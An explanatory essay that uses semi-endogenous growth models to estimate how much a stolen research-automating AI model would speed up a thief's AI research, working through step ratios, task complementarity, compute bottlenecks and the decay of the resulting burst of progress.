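# A stolen research-automating AI model as a one-time boost to research labour in semi-endogenous growth models

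## The theft and the growth model used to measure it

AI companies use their own models for part of the work of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives early examples, including models that helped write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. A research-automating model is an AI model that can do a large share of this work. If a rival company or a foreign state steals such a model and has enough computers to run it, its research labour grows almost overnight. The question is whether this speeds up the thief's research temporarily or permanently.

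In 1995, the economist Charles Jones introduced an equation that relates the number of researchers in an economy to the pace of discovery. Under his assumptions, stealing the AI model speeds up the thief's progress temporarily. Progress then slows to its old rate, but the thief stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The thief takes the model's weights, which *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes as the "numerical weights and biases" that developers of open models publish for download. Training sets these numbers, and together with the program that runs them they determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it at almost no cost. Economists call such a good nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones,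 2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Once somebody has written the code, a million workers can use it at the same time, whereas giving each of them a computer takes a million computers.

The weights of a stolen model are like the spreadsheet in that example, because a single stolen file can serve a thousand AI researchers at once and the victim still has the original. The chips are like the computers, because every running copy occupies some of them. Ord therefore writes the amount of AI labour as the computing power devoted to research times the efficiency with which the software uses it. The thief skips the years it takes to train a human researcher, but gets only as many AI researchers as its own computers can run.

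*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that Banerjee, its author, calls hastily written, describes the motive for the theft. Suppose that OpenAI internally uses a model that makes its AI research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could use it internally to speed up its own research fivefold, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to leapfrog ahead. Banerjee argues that weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how its developers built it, although a model trained on its developer's internal documents might reveal trade secrets when prompted. Banerjee also thinks that a thief able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well.

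In a growth model, stolen methods would raise the quality of the thief's software directly, while a stolen model would add labour, which improves the software only as it produces ideas. Counting only the added labour therefore understates the gain of a thief who takes both. The fivefold figure is a hypothetical speed at one moment and does not show how long the thief can sustain it.

### The record so far

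*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper from about 1 October 2026, states that few cases of stolen model weights are known. It describes letters sent to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI by Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley and a senior member of the House select committee on China. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for an account of their defences. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. A growth model can at least show what would have to be true for the gain from a theft to be that large.

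American companies much more often report distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Alper writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases involving Chinese firms such as Moonshot and DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee that November, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities, but it doesn't give the copier the original weights.

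A newer incident comes closer. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, said on 9 November 2026 that criminals had breached it twice in October. It attributes the attack to a financially motivated group. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the data the hackers reached included datasets and other AI-related data. Gil, in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, adds incomplete AI models from a limited number of accounts, and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, specifies that these were a few customers' unfinished model weights. The hackers may well have obtained weights, then, but they were for customers' unfinished models, and none of these reports mentions a frontier laboratory's model.

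The theft of a research-automating model is possible, but there is no good precedent to measure. The economics papers that supply the equations deal with research in general, or with AI companies that improve their own systems. The implications for a thief have to be worked out from those equations, and any numbers used are illustrative.

### The idea production function

The equation is called the idea production function:

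dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Ord writes it this way, but with a different letter for labour, and credits it to Jones's 1995 paper. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also start from it in their sequence of models of AI progress.

A is the technology level. In Jones's work it stands for the stock of ideas in a whole economy. Here it is the quality of the thief's AI software, measured as what a fixed amount of computing power can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar measure, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. They report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A rose 700-fold in seven years, doubling about every nine months. They add that a fuller accounting would include what models can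 do on practical tasks and how the gains depend on scale. The left-hand side of the equation, dA/dt, is how fast A rises, or the flow of new ideas.

R is effective research labour, which is all the research that people and AI systems do, counted in human-researcher equivalents. A theft enters the equation through R. The constant δ sets how productive a unit of that labour is and makes the units on both sides of the equation match.

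The duplication parameter, λ, determines how much the flow of ideas grows when more researchers work at the same time. Some of them will try the same thing, and all of them have to coordinate, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. With λ at 0.5, a laboratory that goes from 100 researchers to 200 gets about 1.4 times the flow of ideas, and it needs 400 researchers to double the flow. With λ at 1, doubling the researchers doubles the flow. The effect could be severe for a thousand copies of one model, which might all produce the same ideas, but the equation has no separate term for that.

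The fishing-out parameter, β, measures how fast progress gets harder as A rises. The name compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. If β is 1 and a team of constant size needs one year to double A, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. In general, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last.

Jones reports two values of β, neither of them for AI software, that show how widely it can vary. β is about 0.2 for the density of transistors on computer chips, so a team of constant size would need roughly 15 percent longer for each doubling than for the last. It is about 3 for the productivity of the American economy as a whole if λ is 1, so each doubling would take eight times as long as the one before.

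The exponent on A, 1−β, combines two effects of past discoveries, which supply tools for new ones but also use up the easy ones. Jones sometimes writes this exponent as φ. When β is between 0 and 1, a higher A still helps a given team make larger absolute improvements, but not large enough to maintain the same percentage growth rate. When β is above 1, even the absolute improvements shrink as A rises. Fixed values of λ and β are a simplification, and Cunningham and colleagues instead let the responses they represent change as technology advances, because a bottleneck in data or computing power could weaken them.

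### From Romer to Jones

Jones revised a model that Paul Romer published in 1990. He kept Romer's central point, that ideas are nonrival, but dropped the assumption that β is zero, which means that proportional improvements never get harder to find. Under that assumption, dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a growth rate of δR^λ, which changes only when the number of researchers changes.

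A thief that doubled its research labour by stealing the model would raise its growth rate immediately and permanently, even if it never added another researcher.

The same assumption implies that growth should speed up whenever the number of researchers rises. Jones cites his 2020 work with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb to show that growth has not sped up this way. In the United States, research effort has grown many times over since the 1930s while productivity growth has stayed level or declined. Computer chips are a cleaner case because they are one technology with one obvious measure. Transistor density grew by a steady 35 percent or so a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period doubling it took 18 times as much research effort. If β had been zero, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the wider evidence the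 same way, including studies of software and AI algorithms, as long as one leaves out the extra feedback from AI doing research.

Jones therefore made β positive. Such models are called "semi-endogenous" because growth still comes from people producing ideas inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on the growth of the research force, which is set outside the model. If research labour stays constant, A keeps rising but at an ever smaller percentage rate, so, as Ord notes, even exponential growth is impossible. Steady growth requires the research force to keep growing.

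How fast it must grow takes two lines to work out. Write g for the growth rate of A and n for the growth rate of R:

g = (dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

g constant ⇒ λn − βg = 0 ⇒ g = λn/β

The first line is the idea production function divided by A. For g to stay constant, the researchers' contribution, R^λ, must grow as fast as the difficulty, A^β. The contribution grows at the rate λn and the difficulty at the rate βg, so g = λn/β. Jones calls the path on which A grows at this constant rate the balanced growth path.

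Both rates are in log points, so an n of 0.86 means that research labour multiplies by about 2.4 every year. If β is twice λ, then A grows at 0.43, which means it multiplies by about 1.5 every year. In Jones's account of the whole economy, the research force can grow in the long run only as fast as the population. An AI developer can grow its research labour faster than that for years by hiring and buying chips, so n for a single laboratory depends more on its budget than on population growth.

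The equation was written for whole economies, so applying it to a single thief calls for some caution. Jones warns against applying it country by country, since nobody thinks that Luxembourg or Singapore grows only from its own researchers' ideas. A thief also reads published papers and downloads open models, so its technology level would rise from other people's work with or without the theft. The plain equation has no term for that.

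### Level effects and growth effects

The long-run growth rate, λn/β, depends on the growth rate of research labour, n, but not on its amount, R. A theft that multiplies R once and leaves n unchanged therefore cannot change the long-run growth rate. It does raise the level of the balanced growth path, because A is proportional to R^(λ/β) along that path.

This is a level effect, meaning a lasting rise in A relative to the no-theft path with no change in the long-run growth rate. Under Romer's assumption, the thief would instead get a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. Some models of AI research also produce a growth effect when better software adds to the AI workforce.

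Jones gives an example of a level effect similar to the theft. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive and every researcher gets 20 years of it, they are each about 2.7 times as productive as an unschooled researcher. This has the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by 2.7. But the gain does not compound from one generation to the next, so a constant length of schooling cannot sustain growth.

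The table compares two possible effects of the theft on a thief whose A would otherwise have doubled every year. In the first case, a level effect eventually makes A four times what it would have been, as would happen if research labour quadrupled and λ equalled β. In the second, a growth effect makes A multiply by 2.5 a year instead of 2. The table gives A as a multiple of what it would have been without the theft, and assumes that the level effect is complete by the fifth year.

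| Years after the theft | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4 | 9.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 87 |

With a level effect, the thief reaches every later technology level two years sooner than it would have without the theft. With a growth effect, this lead is less than two years for the first several years but keeps growing without limit.

That early overlap makes the two hard to tell apart in a short run of data. US economic growth since 1950 is an example. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20 percent of it. The rest came from changes such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research, which in his model can raise the level of income but cannot sustain growth indefinitely. These changes have nonetheless kept US growth well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years.

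## From stolen weights to a number of effective researchers

The step ratio, m, is the thief's effective research labour just after the theft divided by its effective research labour just before. Everything the growth model implies about the theft depends on m. The weights alone don't determine m, so it has to be estimated from the thief's chips, the number of copies those chips can run, the speed and quality of each copy, and the share of research the model can do.

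### Counting the copies

The starting point is inference compute, which is the computing power that runs a finished model rather than training a new one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. In slightly different letters, they write research labour as:

R = H + X, with X = A·K/c

H is the number of human researchers and X is the labour the AI adds. As in Ord's formula, that labour is the inference compute devoted to research, K, times the efficiency of the software, A. Dividing this product by c, the compute needed to run one copy, gives the number of copies. On the day of the theft, A is the efficiency of the stolen model, since the thief has had no time to improve it.

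The number of copies can be large because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a developer with enough computing power to train a frontier model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. The thief doesn't have to train the model, so it can use its chips to run copies immediately. With 1 percent of the developer's computing power, it could still run thousands of copies.

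A copy may do much more or much less research than a human researcher, though. It may think faster and it works through the night, but it may also need much more thinking to reach the same result. Forethought considers the possibility that the first models able to automate AI research will need thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Forethought's later report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), makes the much more generous assumption that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, all as capable as the human and thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. One copy is worth 30 researchers under the generous assumption and less than a thousandth of a researcher under the pessimistic one, so the number of copies is not enough to estimate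 research labour.

Suppose, then, that a thief employs 1,000 researchers and can spare 20,000 chips. Each copy of the stolen model occupies two chips, so the thief can run 10,000 copies. For comparison, Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Each of the thief's copies gets through four times as much work in a week as a person, but needs ten times as much work to produce a result of the same quality. The copies are then worth 10,000 × 4 / 10 = 4,000 researchers, and if they can do every research task:

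m = (1,000 + 4,000) / 1,000 = 5

The numbers are invented to give a convenient example for the growth model. In the example, the thief's original 1,000 researchers are all people. If the 20,000 chips were already running a weaker model of the thief's own, we would have to subtract that model's work from the 4,000.

The sum also gives the same total for 1,000 fast copies that each do the work of four people as for 4,000 slower copies that each do the work of one. The 1,000 fast copies would probably duplicate less of each other's work, because fewer of them would be working in parallel.

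### Tasks the model cannot do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to adding up researchers in this way. If research labour is a single sum, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

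Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. For tasks the AI can do, quality and cost are interchangeable, so a thief can make up for a mediocre model by running more of it. People have to do any task the AI can't do at all, however many copies the thief runs.

The tasks are also complements, meaning that extra work on one is worth less when the others lag behind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude, the company's model, was writing so much of the code. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the rule that when one part of a process speeds up, the next slowest part becomes the limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. With people still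 reviewing the code, an eightfold rise in its volume doesn't make the research eight times as fast.

Tadepalli's formula for research capacity takes this into account. With H for the human staff, it is:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

α is the share of research tasks that the AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage of work on others. When σ is zero, extra work can't make up for a shortage at all, and when σ is below 1, the tasks are complements. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from GATE, a model of AI automation built by the research organisation Epoch AI. The formula gives the most research that a laboratory could get from its people and chips by assigning them optimally to tasks.

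Now suppose that the stolen model can do only half of the tasks. Measuring everything in multiples of the thief's staff, H is 1, X is 4 and α is 0.5:

R/H = [0.5^1.64 × 4^(−0.64) + 0.5^1.64]^(−1.56)

R/H = [0.132 + 0.321]^(−1.56) ≈ 3.4

So m is about 3.4 instead of 5, because the extra labour is spread unevenly across the tasks. The 1,000 people used to cover all of the tasks and now cover half of them, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labour as before. Each task in the other half gets eight times as much. The average of two and eight is five, but the tasks are complements, so the half with less labour limits the gain from the other half.

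How much the tasks done by people limit m depends on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. Tadepalli allows for values from 0 to 0.83. At 0, those tasks alone would set the pace and m would be 2, while at 0.83 m would be about 3.8.

Buying more chips only partly solves the problem. If the thief doubled its AI labour to 8,000 equivalents, with σ back at 0.61, m would rise from 3.4 to 4.1. Even with unlimited AI labour it could not exceed a ceiling, which Tadepalli derives by letting X grow without bound:

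highest possible m = (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If half of the tasks can be automated, this comes to 2^2.56, or about 5.9, so even a thief with every chip in the world would get less than a sixfold increase from this model.

The table gives m and its ceiling for models that can do different shares of the work, with σ set to 0.61. The figures come from applying Tadepalli's formula to the thief with 1,000 researchers.

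| Share of tasks the AI can do | m with 4,000 equivalents of AI labour | m with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 75% | 4.9 | 35 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |

Going down the table, the thief's main constraint shifts from the model's capability to the supply of chips. If the model can do a quarter of the tasks, 4,000 equivalents already bring the thief close to the ceiling, so more chips would be nearly useless and the thief would need a more capable model. If the model can do three quarters of the tasks, the ceiling is far away and the thief is limited by chips.

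In the last row, m reaches the full 5 even though the model can't do every task. AI supplies 4,000 of the 5,000 units of labour, or 80 percent, so once it can do 80 percent of the tasks, the thief can spread labour evenly over all of them and no task lags behind. If the model could do more, some of the staff would work on tasks the AI can also do, and m would stay at 5.

The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the thief immediately assigns people and copies of the model to the right tasks. No real laboratory would manage this, so each figure is an upper limit for its row.

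### Experiments need chips too

Tadepalli's formula covers only thinking, coding and reviewing. AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, usually small ones, and this takes chips too. Tadepalli names this experimental compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks the formula leaves out.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 percent went to experiments, defined as training that didn't directly affect a released model. They found no data on how much computing power the laboratories use to run AI researchers. A thief would have to divide its chips between running copies of the stolen model and running experiments.

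Whether this matters depends on how well research labour can substitute for experiments. The 4,000 extra researchers might get by with the same chips by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out whether chips and researchers are substitutes or complements from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, and they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to chips in response. The two are substitutes if compute per employee rises by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in the relative price of compute, and complements if it rises by less. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

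In their baseline version, which counts raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58. The two are therefore good substitutes, so the thief's AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that assumes larger models need larger experiments. It counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, researchers and experiments would be perfect complements, and adding 4,000 AI researchers without adding experiments would not speed up the thief's research.

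The results differ so much because the price of computing power fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the baseline version, the companies therefore seem to have used more chips because computing power became relatively cheaper, whereas in the frontier-experiments version they seem to have needed more chips even though experiments became relatively more expensive.

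The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the frontier-experiments version because it amounts to assuming that the number of experiments never changed. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research. They caution that it isn't obvious which version to believe, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

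Other estimates rely on the judgement of people in the field and mostly fall between the extremes. Forethought estimates that 900 times as much research labour, with no more chips for experiments, would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If the same proportional relationship held for smaller increases, five times the labour would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. This figure accounts for both duplicated work and the shortage of chips. Forethought also cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40 percent.

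In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considers almost exactly the example's case and guesses that overall AI progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implies a much weaker effect. The company wrote that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observes. Redwood Research interprets this as a gain of about fortyfold and finds the estimate hard to believe.

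For the thief with 1,000 researchers, an m of 5 is therefore best understood as the increase in labour if there are enough chips for experiments. If chips run short, the effect on the thief's research is the same as that of a smaller m.

### How much AI research AI does now

The formula needs a value for α, and the nearest thing to a measurement is Anthropic's September 2026 index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated it is.

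The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human in the loop). Raj explains that at level 3 the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26 percent of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

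Tadepalli says these are shares of staff time, which is also how the formula weights tasks, so one could try them as values of α. For a thief with 4,000 equivalents of AI labour, an α of 26 percent gives an m of about 1.9, and an α of 90 percent gives the full 5. Neither value is quite right. Work at level 3 still needs a person's close attention, so 90 percent is too high for the share that AI can take over. Even work at level 4 needs supervision. But the index measures what Claude does at Anthropic, which could be less than what it can do.

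Anthropic reported all of this itself, and its own model did the rating. It has published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings, so outsiders can't recalculate the result. Raj reports that the company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics.

Productivity figures are another kind of evidence, and most of them are also self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues collect several. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Even if staff did complete their own tasks four times as fast, the whole laboratory would not be four times as productive, because labour is only one input to research.

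OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase shows that OpenAI considers this work worth much more computing power than before, but without the starting share we can't tell how much of the research AI now does. Ghaffary mentions a further update from OpenAI in early September on its efforts to automate research in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

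Performance on tests of specific research skills varies widely between tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results of the developers' own recent tests as mixed. The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but seldom solved complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both choosing what to work on and carrying it out.

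Tadepalli's formula penalises this kind of unevenness. A thief whose model is very good at optimisation but poor at debugging would soon have more optimised code than its staff could debug.

### The delay before the model is useful

The step ratio describes a sudden jump, but a thief can't put 10,000 copies to work on the day it obtains the weights. It first has to get the model running efficiently on its own chips. It also needs software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks, and has to build this itself if it took only the weights. It then has to give the copies access to its code and data, and its staff have to learn which tasks to hand over and how to check the results. Cunningham and colleagues point out more generally that people may go on doing research that AI could do just as well, because new technology spreads slowly or because regulation prevents the switch to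 AI.

Anthropic's index gives a rough idea of the time involved. At Anthropic, which built Claude and knows it best, the share of work that Claude leads took six months to rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Some of that rise must reflect improvements in Claude, which a thief would get all at once, but the part that came from reorganising the work would take the thief time too. The thief's effective labour would then climb over some months, through values like those in the upper rows of the table, to its full m.

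A delay can also make the eventual jump smaller. Suppose the thief's human research staff grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, while the chips set aside for the stolen model still provide the equivalent of 4,000 researchers. If the model could do every task but took six months to put to work, the thief would by then have about 1,500 human researchers, and m would be 3.6 instead of 5. After a year it would have about 2,400, and m would be 2.7. If the thief instead added chips as fast as it hired people, m would still be 5 and the delay would only postpone the gain.

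## How the burst of progress rises and fades

Suppose the thief with 1,000 researchers gets the full step ratio of 5, with no delay and enough chips for its experiments. Before the theft, its research labour, R, grew at a steady rate n. On the day of the theft, R jumps to m times its old value. It then grows at n again, so it stays m times as large as it would have been without the theft.

This would be hard for the thief. If R grows 2.4-fold a year, after a year the thief needs about 2,400 people and enough copies of the model to do the work of another 9,500, up from 4,000 at the start. This case also leaves out any extra copies that better software would let the thief run on the same chips.

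Jones solves the idea production function for any starting growth rate, assuming research labour grows at a constant rate. A theft gives the thief a new starting growth rate, so Jones's solution covers both the jump and the fade. Extending his algebra by a few lines gives the comparison with the no-theft path and the formula for the time gained. All the numbers for the thief come from applying these results to the invented example.

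### Adding up the research

To get A itself from the idea production function, multiply both sides by A^(β−1):

A^(β−1) dA/dt = δ R^λ

The left-hand side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Adding up both sides from the day of the theft, when t is 0, gives an equation that Tadepalli also uses:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βδ ∫R^λ

The last term contains the running total of research since the theft, with R raised to the power λ to allow for duplicated work. A given amount of research therefore adds the same amount to A^β whenever the thief does it. If β is 0.5, A^β is the square root of A. Research that raises A from 1 to 4 adds one to the square root, and the same amount of research then raises A from 4 to 9, and then from 9 to 16. Each absolute improvement is larger than the last, but the percentage improvement falls from 300% to 125% to 78%.

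To find the running total without the theft, let R start at R(0) and grow at the rate n:

∫R^λ = R(0)^λ (e^(λnt) − 1)/(λn)

Suppose the thief was on its balanced growth path, with A growing at g* = λn/β. Most of the constants then cancel, which leaves:

without the theft: A(t)^β = A(0)^β e^(λnt)

with the theft: A(t)^β = A(0)^β [1 + M(e^(λnt) − 1)], where M = m^λ

On the first day, the theft multiplies the flow of ideas by a factor M. If m is 5 and λ is 0.5, M is the square root of 5, or about 2.24.

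### The jump and the fade

Dividing the speed at which A rises by A itself gives the growth rate after the theft:

g(t) = g* M / (M − (M−1)e^(−λnt))

At the moment of the theft, the exponential term is 1, so the denominator is 1 and growth is M times its old rate. The exponential term then shrinks towards zero, so the denominator rises towards M and growth falls back towards g*.

If λ and β are both 0.5, which are convenient values rather than estimates, and n is 0.86, growth before the theft is 0.86 log points a year, and the theft raises it to about 1.92. Growth then starts to fall immediately, so A multiplies by 4.8 in the first year, rather than the 6.8 that constant growth of 1.92 would give. Without the theft, A would multiply by 2.4.

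Growth falls after the theft because research gets harder faster than the thief's research force grows. On the balanced growth path, λn equals βg, so the research force grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. The theft leaves λn unchanged but more than doubles βg, so growth starts to fall at the rate β(g − g*), which is about 0.53 log points a year in the example. The fall slows as g approaches g*.

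The table gives the thief's growth rate in log points a year for three step ratios, with the same λ, β and n. Without the theft, the rate would be 0.86 throughout. Excess growth is the growth rate minus 0.86.

| Step ratio | Just after the theft | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | Excess growth halves after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.24 years |
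| 5 | 1.92 | 1.55 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.86 years |
| 20 | 3.85 | 2.30 | 1.74 | 1.28 | 0.95 | 0.47 years |

The last column comes from Jones's formula for the time an economy takes to get halfway back to its long-run growth rate. With Mg* as the starting rate, it becomes:

time for excess growth to halve = ln(1 + 1/M)/(λn)

With a larger M, the thief works through the easier ideas faster and so loses half of the excess sooner. It still grows faster at every date than it would have after a smaller theft.

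The burst has a sharp peak and a long tail because the excess takes longer to halve as it shrinks. With a step ratio of 5, the first halving takes 0.86 years, the second takes another 1.1 years, and later ones take close to 1.6 years each.

In Jones's examples for a whole economy, growth takes decades to fall back towards its long-run rate. With β at 1 and a long-run rate of 1 percent, an economy that starts at 2 percent growth takes 41 years to get halfway back to the long-run rate, and one that starts at 4 percent takes 22. The thief's burst is much shorter because its research force grows much faster. In Jones's example λn is 0.01, and for the thief it is 0.43, so a jump of the same proportion fades 43 times as fast.

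### Very large steps

Even an enormous theft can't keep growth high for long in this model. If m becomes larger and larger, the growth rate at any given time after the theft approaches a ceiling:

highest possible g(t) = g*/(1 − e^(−λnt))

With the example's values, the ceiling is 2.46 after one year and 1.49 after two. A thief with a step ratio of 20 is already at 1.74 and 1.28, so more labour would add little to its growth at those dates. The extra labour would matter mainly in the first weeks and months.

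The equation is also least reliable in those early months. With a step ratio of 20, A rises by 35 percent in the first month, compared with 7 percent without the theft. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that models of this kind may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. Economists have mostly checked them against growth of a few percent a year. In the limit, the models imply that infinite labour produces infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and hardware speed is limited.

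Some work, such as training, may not go faster with more researchers. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model they have already trained. With a step ratio of 20, half of the excess growth would be gone in less than six months, before the thief could finish two such runs in a row.

A thief that couldn't use so much labour at once would probably have a lower and longer burst of progress than the table suggests, because it would find some of the easy ideas later instead of in the first months.

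### How far ahead the thief ends up

Dividing the path with the theft by the path without it gives the thief's technology level as a multiple of what it would have been:

A with the theft / A without it = [1 + (M−1)(1 − e^(−λnt))]^(1/β)

On the day of the theft this ratio is 1, because the thief has gained labour but hasn't yet used it to improve its software. The ratio then rises, quickly at first and more slowly later, towards the full level effect of M^(1/β), which equals m^(λ/β). In the example this is exactly m only because λ and β are equal.

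The table gives the ratio for the same three step ratios. The figures in brackets are the time gained, meaning how many years later the thief would have reached the same technology level without the theft.

| Step ratio | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 (0.2) | 1.31 (0.3) | 1.53 (0.5) | 1.87 (0.7) | 2 (0.8) |
| 5 | 1.54 (0.5) | 2.05 (0.8) | 2.93 (1.3) | 4.38 (1.7) | 5 (1.9) |
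| 20 | 2.79 (1.2) | 4.90 (1.8) | 9.02 (2.6) | 16.5 (3.3) | 20 (3.5) |

The gain in technology level arrives well after the peak in growth. With a step ratio of 5, the thief's technology level after two years is 2.9 times what it would have been without the theft, and it must still rise by another 70 percent relative to that path to reach the full fivefold gain. Its growth rate by then is only about 30 percent above normal, so an outside observer might wrongly conclude that the theft's effect was nearly over.

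These results don't depend much on the thief starting on its balanced growth path. A company that has recently expanded may already be growing faster than g*. The theft multiplies that higher rate by M, and the gain arrives on a different schedule. The company's technology level still ends up m^(λ/β) times what it would have been, because both paths eventually return to growth at g*.

### Time gained

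Without the theft, A^β grows at the rate λn. Dividing the logarithm of the thief's gain in A^β by this rate therefore gives the time gained so far:

time gained = ln[1 + (M−1)(1 − e^(−λnt))]/(λn)

As the burst fades, this approaches:

time gained in the long run = ln(m)/n

The second formula contains neither β nor λ, because λ/β cancels when we divide the final log gain in A, (λ/β) ln(m), by ordinary annual growth, λn/β. If ideas are very hard to find, the theft improves A by less, but the thief would also have taken longer to make each improvement without the stolen model. Both parameters still affect how much the software improves, and λ also affects how soon the thief gains the time.

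The thief already plans to expand its research force at a rate of 0.86 per year, which would make it five times as large in 1.9 years. The theft provides that increase immediately, and the thief's research labour then stays 1.9 years ahead of where planned hiring alone would have put it.

The thief doesn't gain the whole 1.9 years immediately, because the theft gives it a future research workforce but leaves its software at today's level. It has skipped the research it would have done in between. This missing research is a fixed amount, so it matters less as the thief's total research grows each year. The thief is 0.8 years ahead of its old path after one year and 1.7 years ahead after five.

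The time gained depends heavily on n. Tadepalli's value of 0.86 comes from the growth of staff at frontier laboratories since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. One underlying estimate is that OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year, and another, based on Epoch AI data, is that staff at AI laboratories grew 2.4-fold a year. Tadepalli allows for values of n from 0.64 to 1.15. A step ratio of 5 gains the thief 2.5 years at the low end of that range and 1.4 years at the high end.

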